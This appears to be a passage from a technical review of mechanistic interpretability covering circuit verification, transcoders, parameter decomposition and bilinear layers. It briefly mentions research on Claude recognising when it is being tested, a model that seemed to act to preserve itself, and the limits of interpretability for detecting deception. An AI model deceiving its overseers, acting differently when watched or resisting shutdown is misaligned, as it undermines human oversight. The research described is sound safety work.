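Even so, they regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. All four depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. If x is always positive, the substitute that outputs x instead of |x| never violates any of them. Someone who plans to suppress features or study unusual prompts should therefore include those cases in the test. Choosing cases at random may miss the worst ones, so some methods for splitting weights search for the most damaging ablations instead.

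## Check whether the circuit is correct and whether it is the only one

Tests on an ordinary language model can't fully confirm a circuit, because nobody knows which parts the model uses. Researchers need a network where they already know which parts are used to measure how often a method finds the right ones. They also need to know whether a different circuit would have passed the same tests.

### A language model with known parts

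The tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used has known parts, but it only counts characters. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model that writes English. It learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but at each token it keeps only the eight strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore exactly

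output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈v₈,

where each a is the activation of one of the eight neurons and each v is the vector that neuron writes. SAEs and transcoders try to find a short sum of this kind, so here researchers can compare their answer with the true one.

The sparse model's neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. For each of 100 random neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the text that activated the neuron most. It then used only the description to judge whether the neuron would respond to each of 20 new pieces of text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. However, the sparse model's layers are much wider, giving it eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model.

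Circuits in this model can be very small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues kept 11 of the model's 40,960 neurons and set the others to zero, and "eat" still had 95% of its original probability. When they removed only those 11, it fell to 20%. They tried 16 prompts, and for 15 of them a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95%. The median circuit size was 12 neurons.

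### What SAEs and transcoders recover

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the model's middle layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the exact numbers needed for a perfect answer. The researchers matched each neuron's true output vector to the most similar learned feature and recorded the cosine similarity. The table shows the averages.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
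|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 1% | 3.8% |
| Similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The parts are often wrong even though the errors are small. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Perfect recovery would give a similarity of 1, and 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would give a little over 0.2.

The earlier example of feature absorption shows that a method can get the right output from the wrong parts. The single diagonal feature rebuilds the activation for New York perfectly, but its similarity to each of the two true directions is only 0.71.

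The averages probably understate how much of the layer's usual computation the methods found. They weight every neuron equally, whereas the reconstruction error depends mostly on neurons that fire often. About 3.5% of the model's neurons almost never fire, so neither method had much chance to learn their vectors.

The transcoder did better, although it has to predict the layer's output without receiving it as input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can use any convenient set of directions that add up to the right output. A transcoder also has to predict when the layer will add each vector, which rules out many of those sets. The transcoder still did better when they changed the number of active features to 4 or 16 and when they tried two other sparse designs, with a similarity score at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every case.

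This is good evidence for using transcoders instead of SAEs to recover a layer's parts, but the test was unusually favourable to both because the layer adds up a few vectors and the researchers knew how many. An MLP layer in an ordinary model may have no such parts to recover, and transcoder features there can differ between training runs. The exact scores may also be different in large models, since they come from a single layer of a small model trained only on children's stories.

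### Compress the known parts

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse layer to test where polysemantic neurons come from. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate it, and the error was 7.8%. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the activation of every new neuron over the times the sparse neuron was active, then calculated each new neuron's share of the total. About 20 of the new neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the reverse calculation, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical new neuron's total. The two figures are consistent, because there are eight times as many sparse neurons and 20 × 8 = 160.

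One of the new neurons combined sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which have little in common. The new neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the matches.

The experiment is more realistic than the earlier toy models of superposition because its features came from training on text, not from the experimenters. It shows that compressing a sparse layer can produce polysemantic neurons. But ordinary language models aren't made by compressing a sparse layer, so their polysemantic neurons could have a different origin.

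### Many circuits can pass the same test

One of the 16 prompts for the sparse model was "She brushed her hair and looked in the", which the model completes with "mirror". Three neurons alone gave "mirror" 96% of its original probability. But when Korznikov and colleagues removed only those three, "mirror" still had 90.5%. The rest of the model can evidently produce the word, so a different circuit might also have passed the first test.

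*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in several ways.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
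|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To tell whether exactly one of A and B is true, a network could compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then check that both results are true. It could also compute "only A" and "only B", then check whether either is true. Someone who wants to explain the network has to say which method it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

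Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit by itself and found that 85 always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logical steps that matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

So many labels fit because the researcher chooses the threshold that divides a neuron's activations into 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows of the table. With a threshold between 0 and 1, the neuron computes "A or B". With a threshold between 1 and 2, it computes "A and B". Both labels are consistent with everything the neuron does on these inputs.

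They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they took the value of a step from one input and inserted it into the network while it processed another. The network's output had to change exactly as the algorithm's would. They tried only two algorithms, but both had matches that passed every such test, 159 in total, so interventions didn't single out one explanation either.

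Some of these alternatives don't matter much. For example, a circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. XOR also has only four clean inputs, so many different circuits can fit them. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations.

However, a larger network made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

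Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation.

Testing on more inputs helps only if the candidate circuits give different outputs on some of them. The formulas |A − B| and A + B − 2AB both compute XOR when A and B are 0 or 1. Both also give 10 on (0, 10), which is far outside that range. On (2, 1), the first gives 1 and the second gives −1. A researcher could keep whichever formula matches the network there, but training never determined what the network should do with such inputs. One candidate may match the network better on slightly noisy inputs and another on distant ones, with no clear reason to prefer either test.

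### Decide when two explanations are the same

Counting explanations is less alarming if many of them are versions of the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition: two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. No one can check every network, so they use an approximate test that compares two models without first explaining either:

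1. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged.
2. They take two variants of the first model and one of the second, and measure how well a linear map can convert one variant's activations into another's.
3. If the first model's variants are at least as close to each other as to the second model's, they record a 1, and otherwise a 0.
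4. They repeat the comparison with the models' roles reversed and add the two results.

After many rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |average total per round − 1|.

If both models use the same method, their variants should be mixed together and each comparison should be like a coin toss, so the average total is about 1 and congruity is about 1. If they use different methods, each model's variants should always be closer to each other than to the other model's, so the average total is 2 and congruity is 0.

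Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sort the list, and two count the numbers. Variants of the same program had high congruity. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01, so the score can also show that two methods are partly alike.

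They then studied the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia, a family of open language models. The average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, a researcher could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

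The result for the hand-written programs is more convincing because the researchers knew which method each model used. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and design, which could account for some of the gap. The test also needs a circuit to start with, since otherwise nobody knows which components are safe to change. It could reduce a long list of explanations to a few distinct ones, but it wouldn't show which of those is right.

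### Why finding the best circuit is hard

Even if there is only one best circuit, finding it may be infeasible. There are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 11 neurons from the 40,960 in the sparse model, too many to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether any method could avoid such a search in MLPs.

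They found that many of the questions researchers ask are NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a reasonable time on every large input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The table gives their results for one input to the network. A "working" circuit gives the network's output by itself.

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A working circuit of at most a given size | NP-hard |
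| A set of neurons, of at most a given size, whose removal changes the output | NP-hard |
| A set of neurons, of at most a given size, that overlaps every working circuit | NP-hard |
| The number of working circuits of at most a given size | At least as hard |
| A working circuit, plus one neuron that it can't do without | Feasible |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Feasible |

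The first problem stays hard even for networks with few layers and for small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, or find the right answer with high probability, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false.

A circuit is easier to find if it has to meet a weaker requirement, like the one in the fifth row. A researcher can delete neurons one after another until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining neurons form a working circuit, and the restored neuron is essential to it. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron. But the other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary, so Adolfi and colleagues call it quasi-minimal.

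They argue that ACDC, which tests one edge at a time, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find the smallest ones. Suppose two edges add 5 and −5 to a logit. Removing either one changes the logit by 5, so ACDC keeps both, even though removing both would change nothing. Published circuits do contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that two of them approximated the model about as well with 20% of their edges removed.

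Limiting the claim to known inputs also makes a circuit easier to find. Finding a small circuit that works on one input is hard, but researchers can translate the problem into a logic puzzle for which good software exists. Finding one that works on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still, and there is probably no efficient way to translate it into the same kind of puzzle. This difference may partly explain why circuits often pass tests on one dataset and fail on another.

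A researcher who is worried about backups can also pick a small group of neurons they suspect and test whether the behaviour survives the removal of each combination of up to *k* neurons from that group. This is manageable even in a large network, whereas checking every such combination across the whole network is hard in general.

These results concern the worst case, and a trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this. The proofs also require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, while most researchers accept a circuit that comes close. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing some error would make the problem easier.

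### What an approximate circuit is good for

Researchers disagree about whether circuits with these limitations are worth extracting. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why his team at Google DeepMind gave up on completely reverse-engineering models. The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging methods by proxy tasks, which are tasks with measurable results that stand in for a real safety goal.

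This approach lets researchers tell whether a method is useful without knowing the true circuit. If several circuits all predict the effect of an intervention correctly, any of them will do for that purpose. The approach also makes researchers compare complicated methods with simple ones. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he mentioned a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself. His team investigated and concluded that it was just confused.

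This approach isn't meant to prove that a model is safe. Nanda said in the same interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that researchers will never understand a model well enough to rule out deception in this way. But he doubts any other method can provide such a guarantee, and he thinks partial understanding has already been useful.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that people can rarely predict what a major discovery will be good for, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work by its expected uses before they had a theory. Proxy tasks favour methods that already work, so they could lead researchers to abandon a method that needs another ten years.

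In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The three-neuron "mirror" circuit doesn't meet this standard, because it is nearly sufficient but clearly not necessary. His test is causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that shouldn't matter according to the explanation with one from another input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

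Gao argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening in a model. But he acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. He therefore suggests using weaker measures for now and gradually making them stricter. Researchers also have little incentive to use the strict measures, because scores of zero are hard to publish.

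The results on complexity and uniqueness also count against this goal. Finding the smallest circuit may be infeasible, and if one circuit passes Gao's test, others could pass it too. But progress doesn't require finding the smallest circuit or the only one. A larger circuit that includes the backups could be both necessary and sufficient, and researchers can train networks to have simpler circuits, as Gao and others have done by setting most of the weights to zero.

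Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the goal of mechanistic interpretability makes sense. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers, they write that a modern model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components no longer worked as well.

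But a circuit doesn't have to compress a whole model. The "eat" circuit explains one prediction with 11 neurons, and programmers similarly understand large programs one function at a time. It is uncertain whether this can work for everything that matters in a large model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend mechanistic interpretability, acknowledge that its success depends on an unproven conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

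The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. The scrambled malware request is one such case, and its graph was almost all error nodes. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect or change traits such as honesty. But a single pattern for honesty is also a drastic simplification, so researchers would have to test it on unusual inputs too.

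## Split the weights instead of imitating the layers

A transcoder replaces a layer with a network of a different shape, so it can learn steps that the layer never performs. Parameter decomposition avoids this by leaving the network's nonlinear functions in place and splitting its weight matrices. The researcher looks for a way to write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

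The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction, v, and writes one vector, u. A matrix W made of such pieces has the output

Wx = Σ_c u_c (v_c · x).

This holds exactly for every input x, but many different sums equal the same matrix. For example, if W copies two numbers unchanged, we can split it into two pieces that read and write along the axes, or into two that read and write along the diagonals.

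| Input | Outputs of the axis pieces | Outputs of the diagonal pieces |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |

If the network only receives inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1), the axis pieces are the better choice because each input needs only one of them. If it only receives inputs like (1, 1) and (1, −1), the diagonal pieces are better for the same reason. The choice depends on the inputs and on what later layers do with the output, so researchers can't make it from the matrix alone. They have to estimate which pieces matter, even though the pieces add up exactly to the matrix.

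### Three versions of the method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. In its example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. If those weights form one component, removing it should change the output when the network uses that fact, and not otherwise.

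Each component in this version is a complete set of weights, as large as the network. The components are trained so that they add up to the original weights, have low rank, and can reproduce each output when only the few most important ones are used. Measuring importance exactly would require running the network for every combination of removed components, so Braun and colleagues estimated it from gradients. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors, but storing that many full-size sets of weights for a language model would take far too much memory.

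Three of the same researchers reduced the compute the method needs in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They split each matrix separately into rank-one pieces, trained a second network to predict which pieces the original network didn't need, and checked the predictions by randomly weakening those pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for the most damaging removals. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition and were the first to apply the approach to a whole language model, though a small one.

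### How the adversarial version works

The method trains the pieces and the network that predicts their importance together:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, which holds whatever the pieces miss. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.
2. The second network reads the original network's activations and gives each piece an importance, g, between 0 and 1 at every token position.
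3. The method multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1, called a mask. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can stay, shrink or disappear.
4. It runs the original network with these altered weights and measures the KL divergence between the new output and the normal one. It draws some masks at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which changes them step by step to make the divergence larger.
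5. It adjusts the pieces and the second network to reduce the divergence.

The first of three penalties keeps the importances low, so that few pieces count as necessary. The second keeps the remainder small, and the third discourages pieces that are important too often.

The third penalty is necessary because two unrelated mechanisms can fit into one rank-one piece. If one reads v₁, the other reads v₂, and both write u, their sum is a single piece that reads v₁ + v₂. Suppose each mechanism matters on a different 10% of tokens, so the merged piece matters on 20%. A penalty proportional to frequency would be the same whether the mechanisms were merged or separate. The actual penalty grows slightly faster than frequency. If it were frequency to the power 1.1, for example, it would be 0.170 for the merged piece and 0.159 in total for the separate pieces, so training would separate them.

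Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, so they use rank and frequency as proxies. They don't claim that these penalties are the best choice.

### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unimportant pieces together and checking that the output stays the same is not enough, because invented pieces can pass this test. In a counterexample from Bushnaq and colleagues, each training input gets its own invented piece, which reproduces the right output for that input and counts as unimportant for all the others. One more piece, unimportant for every input, makes the pieces sum to the original weights.

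Suppose a network has a single weight, 2, and two training inputs. We can invent three pieces that sum to the weight: 2 for the first input, 2 for the second, and −2 to balance them. On the first input, only the first piece counts as important.

| Pieces left in place on the first input | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| First only | 2 |
| All three | 2 |
| First and second | 4 |
| First and balancing | 0 |

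The decomposition passes if we test only the first two rows, but it is worthless because it amounts to a list of the training inputs with their answers. The problem shows up in the last two rows. We will find such cases if we test with masks that keep some unimportant pieces and remove others.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of pieces explains one input and a second set explains another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In our example, combining the two explanations gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both inputs.

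It also discourages feature splitting, because a narrow piece that copies part of a broader one would disrupt the output whenever a mask left both in place. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training with half, twice and four times as many available pieces as in their main run. The number of pieces in use hardly changed, while their transcoders used more features as the dictionary grew.

### How much the unimportant pieces still matter

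Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on varied text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces but did not split the embedding or unembedding. Of these pieces, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. 205 pieces were important at a typical token position, about 2% of the live ones.

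The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place, always without the remainder. The last column expresses each loss as a percentage of training, so 27% means that the original model predicted text equally well after 27% of its training.

| Pieces in place | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
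| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The first drop, to 82%, comes from leaving out the remainder and corresponds to a small increase in loss. The larger drop comes from removing the pieces that the second network rated unimportant. Random masks do less damage than removing all of these pieces, presumably because they leave half of each piece in place on average. So each "unimportant" piece contributes little, but together they account for much of what the model learned late in training.

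The SAE for one layer of GPT-4 scored 10% on this measure, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their scores of 8% to 27% cover a whole model. The comparison is loose, since 10% of GPT-4's training isn't equivalent to 10% of a tiny model's.

Adversarial masks do much more damage. The longer the search for harmful masks runs, the further the output moves from the original.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original output |
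|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model gave the next token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gives that token a probability of about 44%. At 25.3, the probability would be about one in 100 billion. The search can alter only pieces that the second network scores as at least partly removable, so some combinations of these pieces are essential.

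### How much robustness to ask for

A decomposition can be useful even if it fails some adversarial searches. Suppose 1,000 unimportant pieces each change a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. Random masks typically move the logit by only about 0.09, because the changes nearly cancel. An adversary that removes exactly the 500 downward pieces raises the logit by 5. We would probably still want to leave these 1,000 pieces out of an explanation, because their effects are just interference.

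Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think that requiring complete robustness would rule out good decompositions, but requiring too little would make it impossible to combine explanations. They don't have a full answer, but they suggest requiring the decomposition to survive the removals a researcher might realistically make, on the inputs where the researcher might make them. In a footnote to the edition published by the interpretability company Goodfire, they accept that a description without the interference is only "mostly" faithful to the mechanism.

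This standard is sensible for someone with a particular edit or experiment in mind. It is less helpful for ruling out hidden behaviour, where rare combinations are the ones that matter. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is achievable. They call their search for harmful masks relatively primitive, and suggest replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importances with a scale, so that a researcher could choose between a short, rough description and a long, accurate one.

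### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared three replacements for all four MLP layers: per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders, and the important pieces from their decomposition. At the same level of sparsity, the pieces increased the prediction loss least, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, or active parameters.

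But they had trained the pieces to preserve the model's final output, and the transcoders to match the output of each layer. When they gave all the methods the same objective, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead. The transcoders still did worse on measures they weren't trained for, while the decomposition did well on those too. The pieces may therefore describe the MLP layers more dependably than transcoders do, though not more efficiently.

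The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders, once importances below 0.1 were ignored. The researchers tested this by giving a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asking it to find the odd one out.

### A circuit with 150 pieces or with six

Bushnaq and colleagues extract a circuit by using the pieces as nodes and estimating the edges from gradients. They then train new importances for the prompt, and these only have to preserve one prediction.

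Given "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They pruned the graph twice. The first time, they tested it with random and adversarial masks during the pruning, which kept 150 pieces. The second time, they removed every piece outside the graph, which kept six. The table gives the probability of "her" under three tests.

| Test | 150-piece graph | Six-piece graph |
|---|---|---|
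| Keep only the graph | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks outside the graph | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks outside the graph | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph has two paths, and both are easy to read. In one, pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and the last attention layer carries the information that she is female to the next position. In the other, MLP pieces respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. The six pieces also work on "The lady lost". This would be an excellent result by the usual test, which keeps the circuit and removes everything else.

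The adversarial test shows how much the six-piece graph leaves out. Its pieces can produce "her", but they don't suppress the paths in the model that would produce different words. Removing everything else removes those paths too, which explains why the small graph predicts "her" more confidently than the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues believe much of the circuit literature has this problem, because most methods remove all the excluded parts at once. Even the 150-piece graph loses some of the original probability, so it is incomplete too.

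In another example, the model must close an angle bracket and gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing the output pieces of the circuit's first attention layer at the final position lowers that probability to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the circuit has almost no effect when everything outside the circuit is also removed. With adversarial masks, removing them lowers the probability to 0.021, close to the effect in the real model. This is good evidence that, at least in this case, the stricter test can identify parts that ordinary pruning would wrongly discard.

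Because the pieces are parts of the weights, a researcher can also edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one piece's output so that the model completed emoticons with an "o" for a surprised face, though they acknowledge that they chose an easy case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the edit did.

### Attention computations that span several heads

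Parameter decomposition can also find attention computations that several heads share, because it doesn't treat heads as separate units. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, as do the key matrices, so a single piece can span every head.

Each head's attention score then splits exactly into a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, plus terms for the remainders. These pairs come from the weights. Kamath and colleagues split scores in a similar way, but they use pairs from SAE features, which miss part of the activations.

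Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model's attention to the previous token comes largely from one query piece and one key piece, which are important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens respectively and have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece made little difference. One head in the second layer attends to the previous token most, with about 60% of its attention there on average, so a researcher who treats heads as nodes would label it a "previous token head" even though other heads contribute. The heads seem to copy different information from the previous token, which may be why the model uses several, but the evidence for this is weak.

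Another pair detects phrases such as "it is". The query piece responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and the key piece to "it". The query piece is active on most such verbs but usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came before. The pair sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This computation is less spread out than the first and occurs mainly in two heads.

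### Which errors go and which remain

With every piece and the remainder in place, the altered network is identical to the original on all inputs. Attention, normalisation and the MLP layers' nonlinear functions run as usual. Unlike an error node, the remainder is the same fixed matrix for every prompt. Parameter decomposition therefore removes the error that comes from imitating a layer.

The error from selection remains because a circuit still leaves out most pieces, and the results above show that these can matter. Splitting the weights exactly doesn't settle which pieces to keep. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a one-layer transformer completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The score for each possible completion splits exactly into contributions from separate paths, but it is unclear which weights are useful and which add noise without doing much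 harm to the model's performance.

The nonlinear functions are also as hard to explain as before. If two pieces supply the inputs of the neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), we still can't split its output between them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a prompt but not the function that connects them, so we can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The edges can also be misleading where a softmax is saturated, because they come from gradients. A preliminary analysis suggests that pieces interact more simply inside MLP layers than they could in the worst case, but the team calls this far from definitive.

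### Decompositions that approximate gradients or weights

Two other methods look for structure in the weights but don't require the parts to add up exactly to the original weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) split gradients in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They calculate how each weight would have to change to move the network's output for one input towards or away from its output for another. They then look for a set of low-rank directions in the weights such that a few of them can approximately rebuild any given gradient.

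The five directions lined up almost perfectly with the true features in the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, but the reconstruction error was 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference when several features are present, and expect less interference in networks with more dimensions. Changing the weights along one direction mainly affected the matching feature. But a gradient describes only small changes, and they found that switching off a computation completely is harder in more complicated networks.

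*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the weights themselves. It replaces a matrix W with a product AB in which most entries of both A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few numbers and writes a few others. W can also be written as an exact product, but the units then connect to nearly everything. In a test on GPT-2 Small, circuits built from two exact products needed more connections than circuits built from the sparse one to reproduce the same behaviour.

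The sparse product can't match W exactly, so the method normally minimises the error on activations from sample text. A second variant uses no text and stays as close as possible to W itself. With half as many connections as in the main setting, the second variant's error in the weights was 37%, compared with 41% for the normal method, but the normal method predicted text better.

The method's main advantage is that it needs little data. When Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix, they matched the prediction loss of transcoders with less than 1% of the data, and the resulting circuits had fewer connections. This was also true for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model. However, counting connections favours a method designed to have few. Some of those connections also lead to individual entries of the residual stream, which have no particular meaning in the architecture.

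Errors accumulated when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, and the prediction loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero weights on more text lowered it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained with sparse weights from the start. But this adjustment optimizes the model's predictions rather than its similarity to GPT-2, so the adjusted model may compute its predictions differently from GPT-2. The units also aren't unique, and can change with the sample text, the starting values and the number of connections allowed.

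Yan and colleagues also tried adversarial parameter decomposition on a single GPT-2 matrix. The prediction loss of the version trained on the model's final output stayed too far from the original model's for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a variant that matches the matrix's own output. They chose the settings themselves, and someone with more experience of the method might get better results. Still, this failure is a reason for caution about the claim, in the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models people care about.

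## Train a network whose modules are easier to split

Parameter decomposition leaves a network's nonlinear functions as hard to split as before, but researchers who control the training can change the network itself. One design replaces the usual nonlinear function with multiplication. Another keeps the function but sets nearly all the weights to zero. Both make circuits easier to extract, but they reduce accuracy or increase computing time.

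### Multiply instead of thresholding

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without the nonlinear function, so each neuron just multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. For an input x, neuron a has the activation

g_a = (w_a · x)(v_a · x),

and the layer's output is a weighted sum of these activations, as usual. Multiplying out the brackets gives

g_a = Σ_i Σ_j B_aij x_i x_j, where B_aij = w_ai v_aj.

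The numbers B_aij form a third-order tensor, a table with one index for the neuron and two for the inputs. Each neuron therefore has a matrix with an entry for each pair of inputs, called the interaction matrix. Summing these matrices, weighted by the layer's output weights, gives an interaction matrix for any direction in the layer's output.

For a neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), each entry of the interaction matrix is the product of one weight from (1, 1) and one from (1, −1).

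| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 |

The top-right and bottom-left entries both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum matters. We can replace each with their average, which makes the matrix symmetric.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 |

The neuron computes x₁² − x₂². Both weighted sums include both inputs, but the inputs don't interact, and we can see this from the weights alone.

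A bilinear layer can still fail the test we applied to the other modules, since x₁x₂ isn't a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. But its exact description is much shorter than a ReLU layer's. With 100 input features, a bilinear layer needs at most 100 squares and 4,950 products of pairs, while a ReLU layer can need up to 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

Even 5,050 terms are a lot to read, but linear algebra offers a more compact form. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions u_i of length 1, its eigenvectors, and a number λ_i for each, its eigenvalue, such that

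output = Σ_i λ_i (u_i · x)².

No term multiplies one direction by another, so we can rank the directions by the size of their eigenvalues and examine the largest first. For a neuron that computes x₁x₂, the formula gives ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The two terms are ¼ and −¼ if only one feature is present, so they cancel, and 1 and 0 if both are present, so the output is 1.

### What researchers have read from the weights

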